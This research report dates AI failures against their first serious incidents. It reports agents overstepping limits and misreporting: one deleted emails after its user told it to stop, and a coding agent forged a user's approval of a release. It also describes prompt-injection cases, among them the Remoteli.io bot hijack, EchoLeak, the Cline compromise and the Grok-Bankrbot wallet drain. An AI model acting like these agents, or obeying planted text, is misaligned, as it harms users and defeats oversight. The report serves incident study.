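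The search covered five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring. On 52 test posts, its agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This supports the method, although 52 posts is a small test for a search that started with over three million.

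The incidents included an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and a coding agent that wrote itself a fake message from the user approving a release. Only the attack on the matplotlib maintainer scored 8, and no incident scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say AIID had captured only a small fraction of the incidents. Someone who searched only AIID could therefore date this kind of failure much too late.

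The 698 incidents include "scheming-related" behaviour as well as scheming, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction counts. About three quarters (516) received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Users can fake screenshots, and it is often unclear whether an agent that deleted the wrong files was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood the request.

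Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while all posts that passed the quick check rose only 1.7-fold. More misbehaviour could explain this, but so could better documentation of problems by users or wider use of agents.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence of a *first* incident, because it covers only posts from 12 October 2025 onward. An early hit may only mark the start of the search period. The Replit deletion in July 2025, which happened despite repeated instructions to the agent not to make changes, would be a similar, earlier case. The duplicate check could also miss repeats, because one of its stages merged differently worded accounts only if they appeared within 60 days of each other. If a user retold an old story after three months, the study might count the retelling as a new incident with a later date.

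Posts are still useful for dating incidents, because users often write them soon after an event and the platform records the time, but they work best as leads. Most of the harms in the study were minor or easy to reverse, so few of these incidents would count as serious.

### Finding and checking the earliest entry

An entry in an incident database is often dated later than the harm it describes, so the earliest entry may not describe the earliest harm. For example, an entry dated March may describe an injury in February, while one dated June describes an injury in January.

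1. Before searching, write down the identity rule, the severity threshold and the last date the study will cover. Choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to keep a convenient case.
2. Search several databases for the mechanism and the harm as well as the current name of the failure. Include AIID's issues and the OECD's hazards, because editors or software may have misfiled a real harm.
3. List every plausible candidate with its displayed date and what that date refers to. Remove entries in which nobody suffered harm, but keep them in a separate list, since they may help date the first documentation.
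4. Open the sources behind each remaining entry and follow them back to the most direct record available, such as a police report, a court filing, a company's account or the victim's own statement. Copy the sentence that gives the event's date. If there isn't one, enter a range.
5. Check in those sources that the harm reached the threshold, that the AI system contributed to it and that the failure fits the identity rule. Then search for corrections and retractions, including updates at the top of the original announcement.
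6. Sort the candidates again by the earliest date on which each event could have happened. Keep checking later entries if the harm they describe might have begun before the current leading candidate.
7. Search outside the databases for anything earlier, especially in regulators' files, local news and public posts. Companies may hold older records, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing these.
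8. Save the date of the search, a copy of the entries and the reason for rejecting each earlier candidate.

The saved copy matters because the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The database also took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits in its data collection, so if the first incident appears to date from 2023, 2022 is worth searching again by other means. If nothing earlier turns up, the result is the earliest *known* serious incident, and the date may still change.

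## Severity scales and legal thresholds for a serious incident

Which event counts as a failure's first serious incident depends on how much harm the researcher requires. With a very low threshold, the AI agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer in February 2026 caused a serious incident. With a threshold of more than 50 casualties, very few AI failures have caused one. Raising the threshold can move the incident date later but never earlier, so a stricter definition can make the warning period look longer. Lawmakers and researchers have written several definitions that a study can adopt.

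### How existing definitions compare

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, for example to health, infrastructure, human rights or property. The incident is serious if it causes a death, a serious violation of rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the OECD also has a category for AI disasters.

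The EU's list is almost the same. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists four outcomes that make an incident serious: a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the third lacks the word "serious", so on a literal reading any breach of those obligations is enough. The threshold for harm to health is also fairly low. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, under the draft guidance, serious harm to health includes temporary impairment of a bodily function and any condition that requires a hospital stay.

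California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and sets two thresholds for harm. If a developer loses control of a model, one injury is enough. For other harms, such as those from a cyberattack or a weapon the model helped build, a single event must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to one trigger that requires no confirmed harm, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls.

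New York's RAISE Act is similar. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers.

Two research scales classify incidents already on record and create no duty to report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies cases mainly by whether tangible harm happened, nearly happened or could happen, and treats intangible harms such as discrimination separately. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT rates the severity of each case in 13 categories of harm, where level 4 means severe and level 5 means catastrophic.

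| Standard | Harms covered | Threshold | Who decides | Deadline | Reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | One death, or "serious" harm | Whoever applies it | None | Not a reporting system |
| EU, high-risk systems | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, environment | One death, "serious" harm, or a rights breach | Provider, then a regulator | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish |
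| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | As above | As above | Developer, then the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, property damage, deception of the developer | From one injury to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Developer, then the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only anonymised summaries, from 2027 |
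| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | Mostly catastrophic scale | Developer, then the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | No duty to publish |
| CSET | Tangible and intangible harm | Harm happened, nearly happened or could happen | Human annotators | None | Yes |
| MIT | 13 categories | Level 4 of 5 for "severe" | A language model | None | Yes |

### What applies in December 2026

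SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU timeline is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has applied since 2 February 2025, but the duty to report one comes from Article 73, which covers "high-risk" systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring, and in some regulated products). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for this duty.

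The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), obligations that the amendments do not address keep their original dates, which would mean that Article 73 already applies. But Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules when it described the provisional deal.

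In practice, the duty probably binds almost nobody yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The Council of the EU text also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, with some exceptions, unless their designs later change significantly. A lack of Article 73 reports in December 2026 is therefore not evidence that serious incidents have been rare.

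Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which the European Commission (2025) distinguishes from Article 73 in its draft guidance. Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus leaves the obligations for general-purpose models in place.

Even when these reporting duties apply in full, they will be an imperfect source of dates. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other incidents, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice Claude's false murder tip, so if a 15-day deadline had applied, a report 87 days after the tip would have been on time.

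The reports may also be scattered. For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of rights breaches, so a search for the first injured patient should start with medical device records. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports go to different bodies and that nobody has to combine or publish them. Researchers will still have to rely on news-based databases for most dates.

### The choices inside a severity scale

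Researchers have to decide whether to count harm that has not happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a progression from a hazard in the system, to a situation that exposes people to it, to a near miss, to a harm event. Only a harm event can be a serious incident, so a researcher who adopts SB 53's definition should leave out its deception trigger. Otherwise, the first serious incident could be a case in which a model deceived its developer but harmed nobody.

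Participants at a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025 identified three disputes over definitions, according to The Future Society. One concerned near misses, and another was whether to include misuse of a system that works as intended, such as a deepfake made for fraud. The OECD's definition includes such misuse because it covers "use". If the failure mode under study is an error by the system itself, such as a wrong dose in a medical note, counting misuse would add events with a different mechanism.

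The number of victims matters most at the top of the scale. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but meets neither of SB 53's catastrophic thresholds. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms, which sets several moderate thresholds. These include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000.

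Any severity scale that covers both injury and financial loss also sets an exchange rate between them, usually implicitly. SB 53 equates 50 casualties with $1 billion, or roughly $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Anyone who finds that rate absurd can avoid it by keeping separate first dates for injury and for financial loss.

Requiring irreversibility can also exclude many events. The EU requires a disruption of infrastructure to be both serious and irreversible, so a two-day power cut might not qualify unless it killed or injured someone or caused serious damage. It can take months to learn whether a disruption is irreversible. A later finding can change whether the event counts, but not its date.

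### Whether raters agree

Words such as "serious" leave room for judgement, and there is little evidence on how consistently people or language models apply them. MIT reports that its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but does not give the figures. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) noted in January that the approach was not yet fully validated.

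Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model with a panel of people on two questions about which database entries matched a given kind of harm. The model's answers fell within the range of the panel's disagreements, but the sample was so small that this is only a sanity check. The better-documented test by Shaffer Shane and colleagues concerned the strength of evidence for scheming. In that test, a model matched the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts matched each other. None of these tests gives a figure for how often two raters would put the same incident on the same side of a severity threshold.

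Rating errors matter more for a first date than for a yearly total, because a single error can change a first date, while wrongly included and wrongly excluded cases may roughly cancel out in a total. Suppose 20 minor incidents came before the first serious one, and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly marking each as serious. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them displaces the true first incident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A person should therefore check the entries that a model rates as serious, in date order, until one is confirmed, and also check earlier entries rated just below the threshold.

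### Deaths linked to chatbots

The causal link is especially hard to judge when someone in distress has talked to a chatbot for weeks, because illness and other events in the person's life may also have contributed. The OECD and the EU accept an indirect link, while CSET requires a direct link to the system's behaviour. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, but for most other incidents the link must be established or reasonably likely. In a lawsuit over a death, the family must prove that the product helped cause it.

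In March 2023 the Belgian press reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about climate change with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. The public account does not give the date of his death, so March 2023 is the latest possible date.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers invented personas. His mother sued in October 2024, alleging that the product had contributed to his death. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish the cause of his death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health,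 according to a CNN report cited by Mengesha and colleagues, but a settlement doesn't establish the cause either.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

A new lawsuit can reveal an earlier death than those already known. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer, but her family did not sue Character.AI until September 2025. Before that, anyone looking for the earliest death in a lawsuit would have chosen Setzer's.

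The table measures each lead time from December 2022, when researchers documented sycophancy. This assumes that sycophancy was the failure involved, which is also unproven.

| What the rule requires | First serious incident | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative publicly blames a chatbot | Belgian man | March 2023 at the latest | At most 3 months |
| A lawsuit blames a chatbot, dated by the death | Peralta | November 2023 | 11 months |
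| The same, using only lawsuits filed by the end of 2024 | Setzer | February 2024 | 14 months |
| A lawsuit blames a chatbot, dated by the filing | Setzer | October 2024 | 22 months |
| A lawsuit blames ChatGPT, dated by the death | Raine | April 2025 | 28 months |
| A lawsuit blames ChatGPT, dated by the filing | Raine | August 2025 | 32 months |
| A court finds that a chatbot contributed | None found | Unknown | Censored |

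The choice of date can also change whether the first mitigation came before the incident. Raine died on 11 April 2025, 16 days before OpenAI's emergency patch against sycophancy, and his parents sued about four months after the patch. Dating the incident by the lawsuit instead of the death would therefore put the patch before the incident.

The date of death is the right incident date under all of these rules. Whether a death counts as a serious incident depends on the standard of causation, and a lawsuit or ruling is evidence of whether that standard is met. It makes sense to label each case as alleged, accepted by the company or found by a court, because the label can then change while the date stays the same.

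### Twelve entries for up to 110,025 instances

Mengesha and colleagues studied the same problem by looking at conversations instead of deaths. They asked how often in a calendar year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a user in the United States sought support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many instances each one represented.

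It found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, representing two instances. It found 12 entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider patterns. Two of those summaries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The instances are conversations, most of them inferred, so these figures are not counts of deaths or injuries.

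The OECD's monitor contained 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general summaries. Four people were harmed in those three cases.

In a separate estimate from usage data, the number of harmful answers rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of those conversations with a harmful answer therefore fell from 60% to 33%. The classification method gave a 59% probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation was not, and a 10% probability that both were growing. In most of the remaining simulations, the trend was too weak to classify.

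The direction of the trend is more reliable than these totals, which rest on strong assumptions. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the estimate applies that share to all chatbots in both years. The rates of bad answers come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so they are probably too high for ordinary ones.

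None of this helps much in dating the first serious incident. An entry about a company's October 2025 statement is dated to the statement, although the conversations it concerns had started earlier. Only the individual cases have a date of injury.

### Harm that accumulates

A threshold for single events can miss a harm that is small each time but affects many people. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that disinformation, lost privacy and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any one incident but add up to significant harm. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population and have no clear beginning or end.

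The paper tested an eight-step incident escalation procedure on ten cases. It worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The matplotlib attack produced only an "alert", the middle of three outcomes. The hardest cases included psychological harm from chatbots and the mass creation of sexual deepfakes with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. The paper is not fully consistent here, since it also reports that both cases reached the severe level once the testers assessed related incidents together.

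It puts the weekly share of ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts at 0.07%, or about 500,000 people. But Mengesha and colleagues quote an OpenAI figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent alone, so the 0.07% can't include all of those users.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The reportable event would then be an abnormal rise in harm. DORA is another model, because it requires financial firms to add together incidents that share a root cause.

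Event-based thresholds are also worth keeping for practical reasons. An event usually has a date, a victim and a system that somebody can investigate. A standing harm would trigger the alarm permanently, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge would make the alarm meaningless. Setting a normal level also requires regular data that mostly only developers hold, in categories they have yet to agree on. A rise above normal shows when the harm changed, which may be years after the first person suffered it.

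Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of penalties discourages people from volunteering information. This is a reason for requiring reports of clear, severe events and using a separate system to identify patterns.

To measure lead times, a researcher can set a total in advance and record the date on which the harm passed it. This works best when harm accumulates quickly. At its peak rate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, Grok would have taken about 15 hours to reach 100,000, and a tenfold change in the threshold would move the date by less than a week. The chatbot conversations are harder to date. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, American users were already receiving about 31,000 harmful answers a week in January 2024, when the estimate starts. Any threshold up to that number therefore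 gives a date in the first week of the year, but the true date could be much earlier.

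## Prompt injection dated under different rules

A lead time depends on other rules besides the severity threshold. Prompt injection is a good case for comparing these rules because people recorded its early history almost day by day, while its first large verified loss came years later. Its lead time ranges from less than zero to four years, depending on the rules.

### How the attack works

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one continuous text. Suppose a company builds a translation app by putting an instruction to translate before whatever the customer types. If the customer's text also contains an instruction, the model may follow that one instead.

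*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the design of these models, which cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document, which can affect every user whose assistant later reads it.

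### Who described it first

Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about the weakness in GPT-3 on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. The evidence is Preamble's own copies of the emails, and the company benefits from being recognised as first, but its account is specific.

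Preamble's web page now shows the date 2 March 2026 at the top. Anyone who copied that date would date the documentation almost four years too late.

Riley Goodside posted the first well-known public examples on Twitter, showing that GPT-3 could be made to obey a sentence instead of translating it as asked. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), where he wrote that Goodside had posted the examples "yesterday", meaning 11 September. But the AI Incident Database's copy of Willison's post shows the tweet dated 12 September, probably because of different time zones.

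Preamble also released a preprint on the weakness, and Willison describes the preprint in his post as very recent. If it appeared before 11 September, it is the earliest public record, probably by only a few days.

Indirect injection has a later starting date. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that a poisoned web page could take control of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Their study is the earliest of the 36 studies and incidents that Brodt and colleagues analysed.

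### Defences

Goodside's examples, which made prompt injection public, also included the earliest known attempt at a defence. One prompt warned GPT-3 about tricks in the text, but the model still obeyed the planted sentence.

Willison proposed a more basic remedy on 12 September, borrowed from databases. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by passing commands and data separately. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but did not know whether it was feasible. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model with separate fields for instructions and input, but the model still followed instructions planted in the input field. In April 2023, Willison added a note that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the kind of model then in use.

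The time to the first proposed mitigation is therefore zero days if Goodside's warning counts and one day if only Willison's proposal does. Counting from Preamble's private report, the figures are 131 and 132 days.

The first shipped defence has no clear date. Cohesity, a data security company, describes two common measures: labelling each part of the text with its source, and training models to give the developer's instructions priority. It calls them "soft signals, not hard boundaries" and does not say when they first appeared in a product.

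Bankrbot is an AI agent that makes cryptocurrency transfers for users of X. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a review published by a company that makes a prompt scanner, reports that Bankrbot blocked all orders from xAI's chatbot Grok between 13 and 15 March 2025, after an attacker had prompted the agents into making a transfer. If that block counts as a mitigation, the first mitigation shipped at most 916 days after Goodside's examples. More general defences probably shipped earlier.

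Researchers who later tested published defences found many of them weaker than first reported. Prompt injection was still unsolved in 2026. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*. In December, Mick McNeil, head of the AI agent company Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

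Some models resist particular attacks. The security company Zscaler found a website with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. It tested 26 models on the page, and four paid, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. But an attacker can keep rewriting the page until one of the other 22 pays.

Incident records add little evidence about which defences work. For 390 of the 487 records in their registry, Kumar and colleagues found no information in the sources about how the system's controls had performed.

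### Early incidents and demonstrations

The first known attack on a live product came within days of the public examples. Willison writes that on 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup, Remoteli.io, released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Strangers quickly took it over. One got it to reply "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Willison (2022), in *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack*, noted that Ars Technica had reported on the pranks by 16 September.

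Willison added a mention of the bot to his original post, which is still dated 12 September. A researcher who used that date for everything in the post would place the incident three days before the bot's release. The bot embarrassed a small company, but that would not count as a serious incident under any plausible severity threshold.

The next candidate is Freysa, a game in which an AI agent controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to release the money. Altogether, 195 players paid for 482 attempts, and in late November 2024 one of them persuaded the agent to hand over about $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of such attacks, but the players had agreed to the risk, so the payout is better treated as a demonstration than as a harm.

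EchoLeak, published in June 2025, is another demonstration. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) correctly describes this as the work of red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Nobody has documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as demonstrated in their registry. Yet Collard (2026) refers to its "devastating reality" in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, and a reader could easily conclude that thieves had used it.

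A database label can create the same false impression. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) concerns a security update to Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser. The OECD classes the entry as an incident, but acknowledges in a note on one of the articles that the article reports no actual harm.

Attempts by real attackers also don't count without a victim. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint reported ten sets of hostile instructions on live websites, including one that told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* names nobody who lost money. Zscaler found payments in the wallet of the attacker behind the website it studied, but none for the amount the page requested.

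### The unauthorised Cline release

The best-documented case of actual harm happened at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed the reports.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply to several messages. Khan (2026) made it public in *Clinejection* on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials, but Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem* that Cline deleted the wrong credential. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they still had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had replaced them all.

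On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking for it. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of affected machines may be different.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report with planted instructions from 28 January, 20 days before the release. Cline's first measure came 12 days after this injection but eight days before the harmful release, so the choice of event date determines whether the measure came before or after the incident. The release date is the better choice, because nobody's computer had received unwanted software in January.

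Bargury also concluded that the attacker had probably copied test messages Khan had left publicly visible while waiting for Cline to respond. If so, documenting the flaw helped cause the incident and shortened the time between the two.

The harm was real but probably not serious. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Cline's users among those harmed, but OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Bargury objected to Cline's low severity rating, but his argument is more about what the attacker could have published than about the harm to users.

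### The first verified large loss

For theft, a reasonable threshold is a loss of $100,000 to somebody who had not agreed to the risk, close to the €100,000 cost threshold in the EU's DORA rules. The earliest verified case above this threshold happened on 4 May 2026. An attacker got Grok to post a message that Bankrbot treated as a command, and Bankrbot transferred three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB out of a wallet tied to Grok's X account.

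The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry written by an AI system, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value near $174,000. It also reports a statement from Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the order, which is better evidence for the cause than the OECD entry.

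The date, cause and gross amount are therefore well supported, but the final loss is less certain. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* cites one report that the attacker returned about 80% of the money and another that the attacker returned all of it. If the first report is right, the net loss was about $35,000, so a threshold based on net losses would exclude the theft.

The same review describes three earlier losses that could replace this one:

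- In March 2025 an attacker reportedly took about $330,000 from the same wallet by "social engineering". This is the theft that led to Bankrbot's block. The review found no first-hand account of it, so it is still unverified.
- On 18 March 2025 the agent AIXBT lost about $106,000. The attacker had broken into its control panel and could give it orders directly, so this was stolen access and not prompt injection.
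- On 22 February 2026 the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $250,000 after a stranger told it a sad story and asked for a small sum. The size of the loss apparently came from a numerical error.

Lobstar Wilde is the hardest case to exclude, because the agent acted on a stranger's text. But the stranger had asked for far less than the threshold, and counting the case would move the incident date only 71 days earlier. If the March 2025 theft is confirmed as prompt injection, the date will move about 14 months earlier.

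There is no verified case up to December 2026 in which prompt injection caused a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Whether direct and indirect injection are one failure

Kumar and colleagues put direct and indirect injection in separate categories, while Brodt and colleagues treat them as two routes for the same attack. The argument for counting them as one failure mode is that they have the same cause, so both would stop if developers could make a model separate instructions from data, as Willison proposed.

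Until then, the practical defences against direct and indirect injection differ. A company can limit direct injection by restricting who may use its assistant, but this does nothing about a hostile email that the assistant reads for a trusted employee. Screening emails can help with indirect injection, but does nothing about a user who types malicious instructions into the assistant.

Real cases also fit poorly into the categories of direct and indirect injection. The pranksters addressed the Remoteli.io bot directly, as in direct injection, but the bot collected their tweets from a public website, as in indirect injection. In the theft of May 2026, the attacker wrote directly to Grok, whose reply then passed the instruction to Bankrbot.

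Direct and indirect injection are best counted as one failure mode when measuring how much warning the field had, because the 2022 descriptions already revealed their shared cause. Someone building an email assistant may still want a separate date for indirect injection, since the February 2023 demonstration was the first to show what could happen to such a product.

Under the same test, SQL injection should not count as part of the failure mode. It also makes a system treat data as commands, but its remedy has not worked for language models.

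### Lead times under different rules

| Date | Event | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Preamble reports privately to OpenAI | First documentation, if private reports count |
| 11 September 2022 | Goodside posts examples and a failed defence | First public documentation, first attempted defence |
| 12 September 2022 | Willison names the attack and proposes separating instructions from data | First use of the name, first proposed structural defence |
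| 15 September 2022 | Remoteli.io releases its bot, and strangers hijack it | First incident of any severity |
| 22 September 2022 | Preamble publishes its report | First documentation, if only a published security report counts |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues attack Bing Chat through a web page | First documentation of indirect injection |
| 13 to 15 March 2025 | Bankrbot blocks orders from Grok | Latest date for the first shipped defence |
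| June 2025 | Aim Labs demonstrates EchoLeak | Demonstrated capability |
| 17 February 2026 | Somebody publishes the altered Cline release | First well-documented unwanted installation of software |
| 4 May 2026 | Bankrbot transfers the tokens | First verified loss above $100,000 |

The next table gives the lead time in days for each pair of documentation and incident dates. Its last two rows use a much narrower identity rule, under which only the flaw in Cline's own system counts as the failure.

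| Documentation date | Remoteli.io bot | Cline release | Theft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble's private report | 135 | 1,386 | 1,462 |
| Goodside's public examples | 4 | 1,255 | 1,331 |
| Preamble's published report | −7 | 1,244 | 1,320 |
| First paper on indirect injection | −166 to −139 | 1,085 to 1,112 | 1,161 to 1,188 |
| Khan's private report to Cline | Does not apply | 47 | Does not apply |
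| Khan's public post | Does not apply | 8 | Does not apply |

The severity threshold affects the lead time most. Counted from Goodside's examples, the lead time is four days if any incident qualifies, and 1,331 days, or about three years and eight months, if the incident must cause a large loss. If it must cause death, serious injury or serious disruption of infrastructure, the case is censored, because no qualifying incident had been found by 5 December 2026. The lead time is then at least 1,546 days.

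The identity rule can matter almost as much. For the Cline release, the lead time is 1,255 days if the failure is prompt injection in general and eight days if it is the published flaw in Cline's system. Both figures are useful, because Cline's developers had the longer period to learn not to let an agent run commands while it read strangers' text, and the shorter one to finish the repair after the flaw was published.

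The choice between private and public documentation matters much less here, because it moves the date by at most 142 days and the lead time is several years. For the Remoteli.io bot, however, that choice determines whether there was any warning.

The public date is the right starting point for the theft of May 2026, because the theft involved xAI's and Bankr's systems, and there is no evidence that either company knew about Preamble's email before it was published.

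## Dated records of software vulnerabilities

Prompt injection is partly a software security problem, and security researchers have studied intervals like these since at least 2000. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it shouldn't. Like an AI failure, it has a date when somebody described it, a date when somebody fixed it and, in some cases, a date when it first did damage.

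Software security also has a shared list of cases, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* that a complete record also names the affected products and versions, the cause, and whether a fix exists. People who write about CVE-2021-44228 all mean one flaw in Log4j, which is common logging software, so they rarely need to argue about what counts as the same flaw.

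The dates are less reliable. The record for that Log4j flaw dates from 26 November 2021 but contained no description until 10 December. Another record, CVE-1999-0145, covers a flaw in the email program Sendmail that became public in 1983, according to jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026).

### Six events and 70 possible orders

In 2021 Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, at Carnegie Mellon University, published a model of how a vulnerability's history can unfold. The university's *Vultron Update* (2023) lists the model's six events. The definitions below come from *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, by CERT/CC, the university's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities. The last column gives a rough AI equivalent for each event.

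| Event | Definition | Nearest equivalent for an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | The software's maker knows about the flaw | Internal documentation |
| Fix ready | The maker has a fix that could be installed | Mitigation developed but not shipped |
| Fix deployed | The fix is running on the vulnerable systems | Mitigation shipped and in use |
| Public aware | The public knows about the flaw | Public documentation |
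| Exploit public | Somebody has published a method of attack that others can repeat | Demonstrated capability |
| Attacks observed | There is evidence that somebody used the flaw in an attack | Incident, if the attack did harm |

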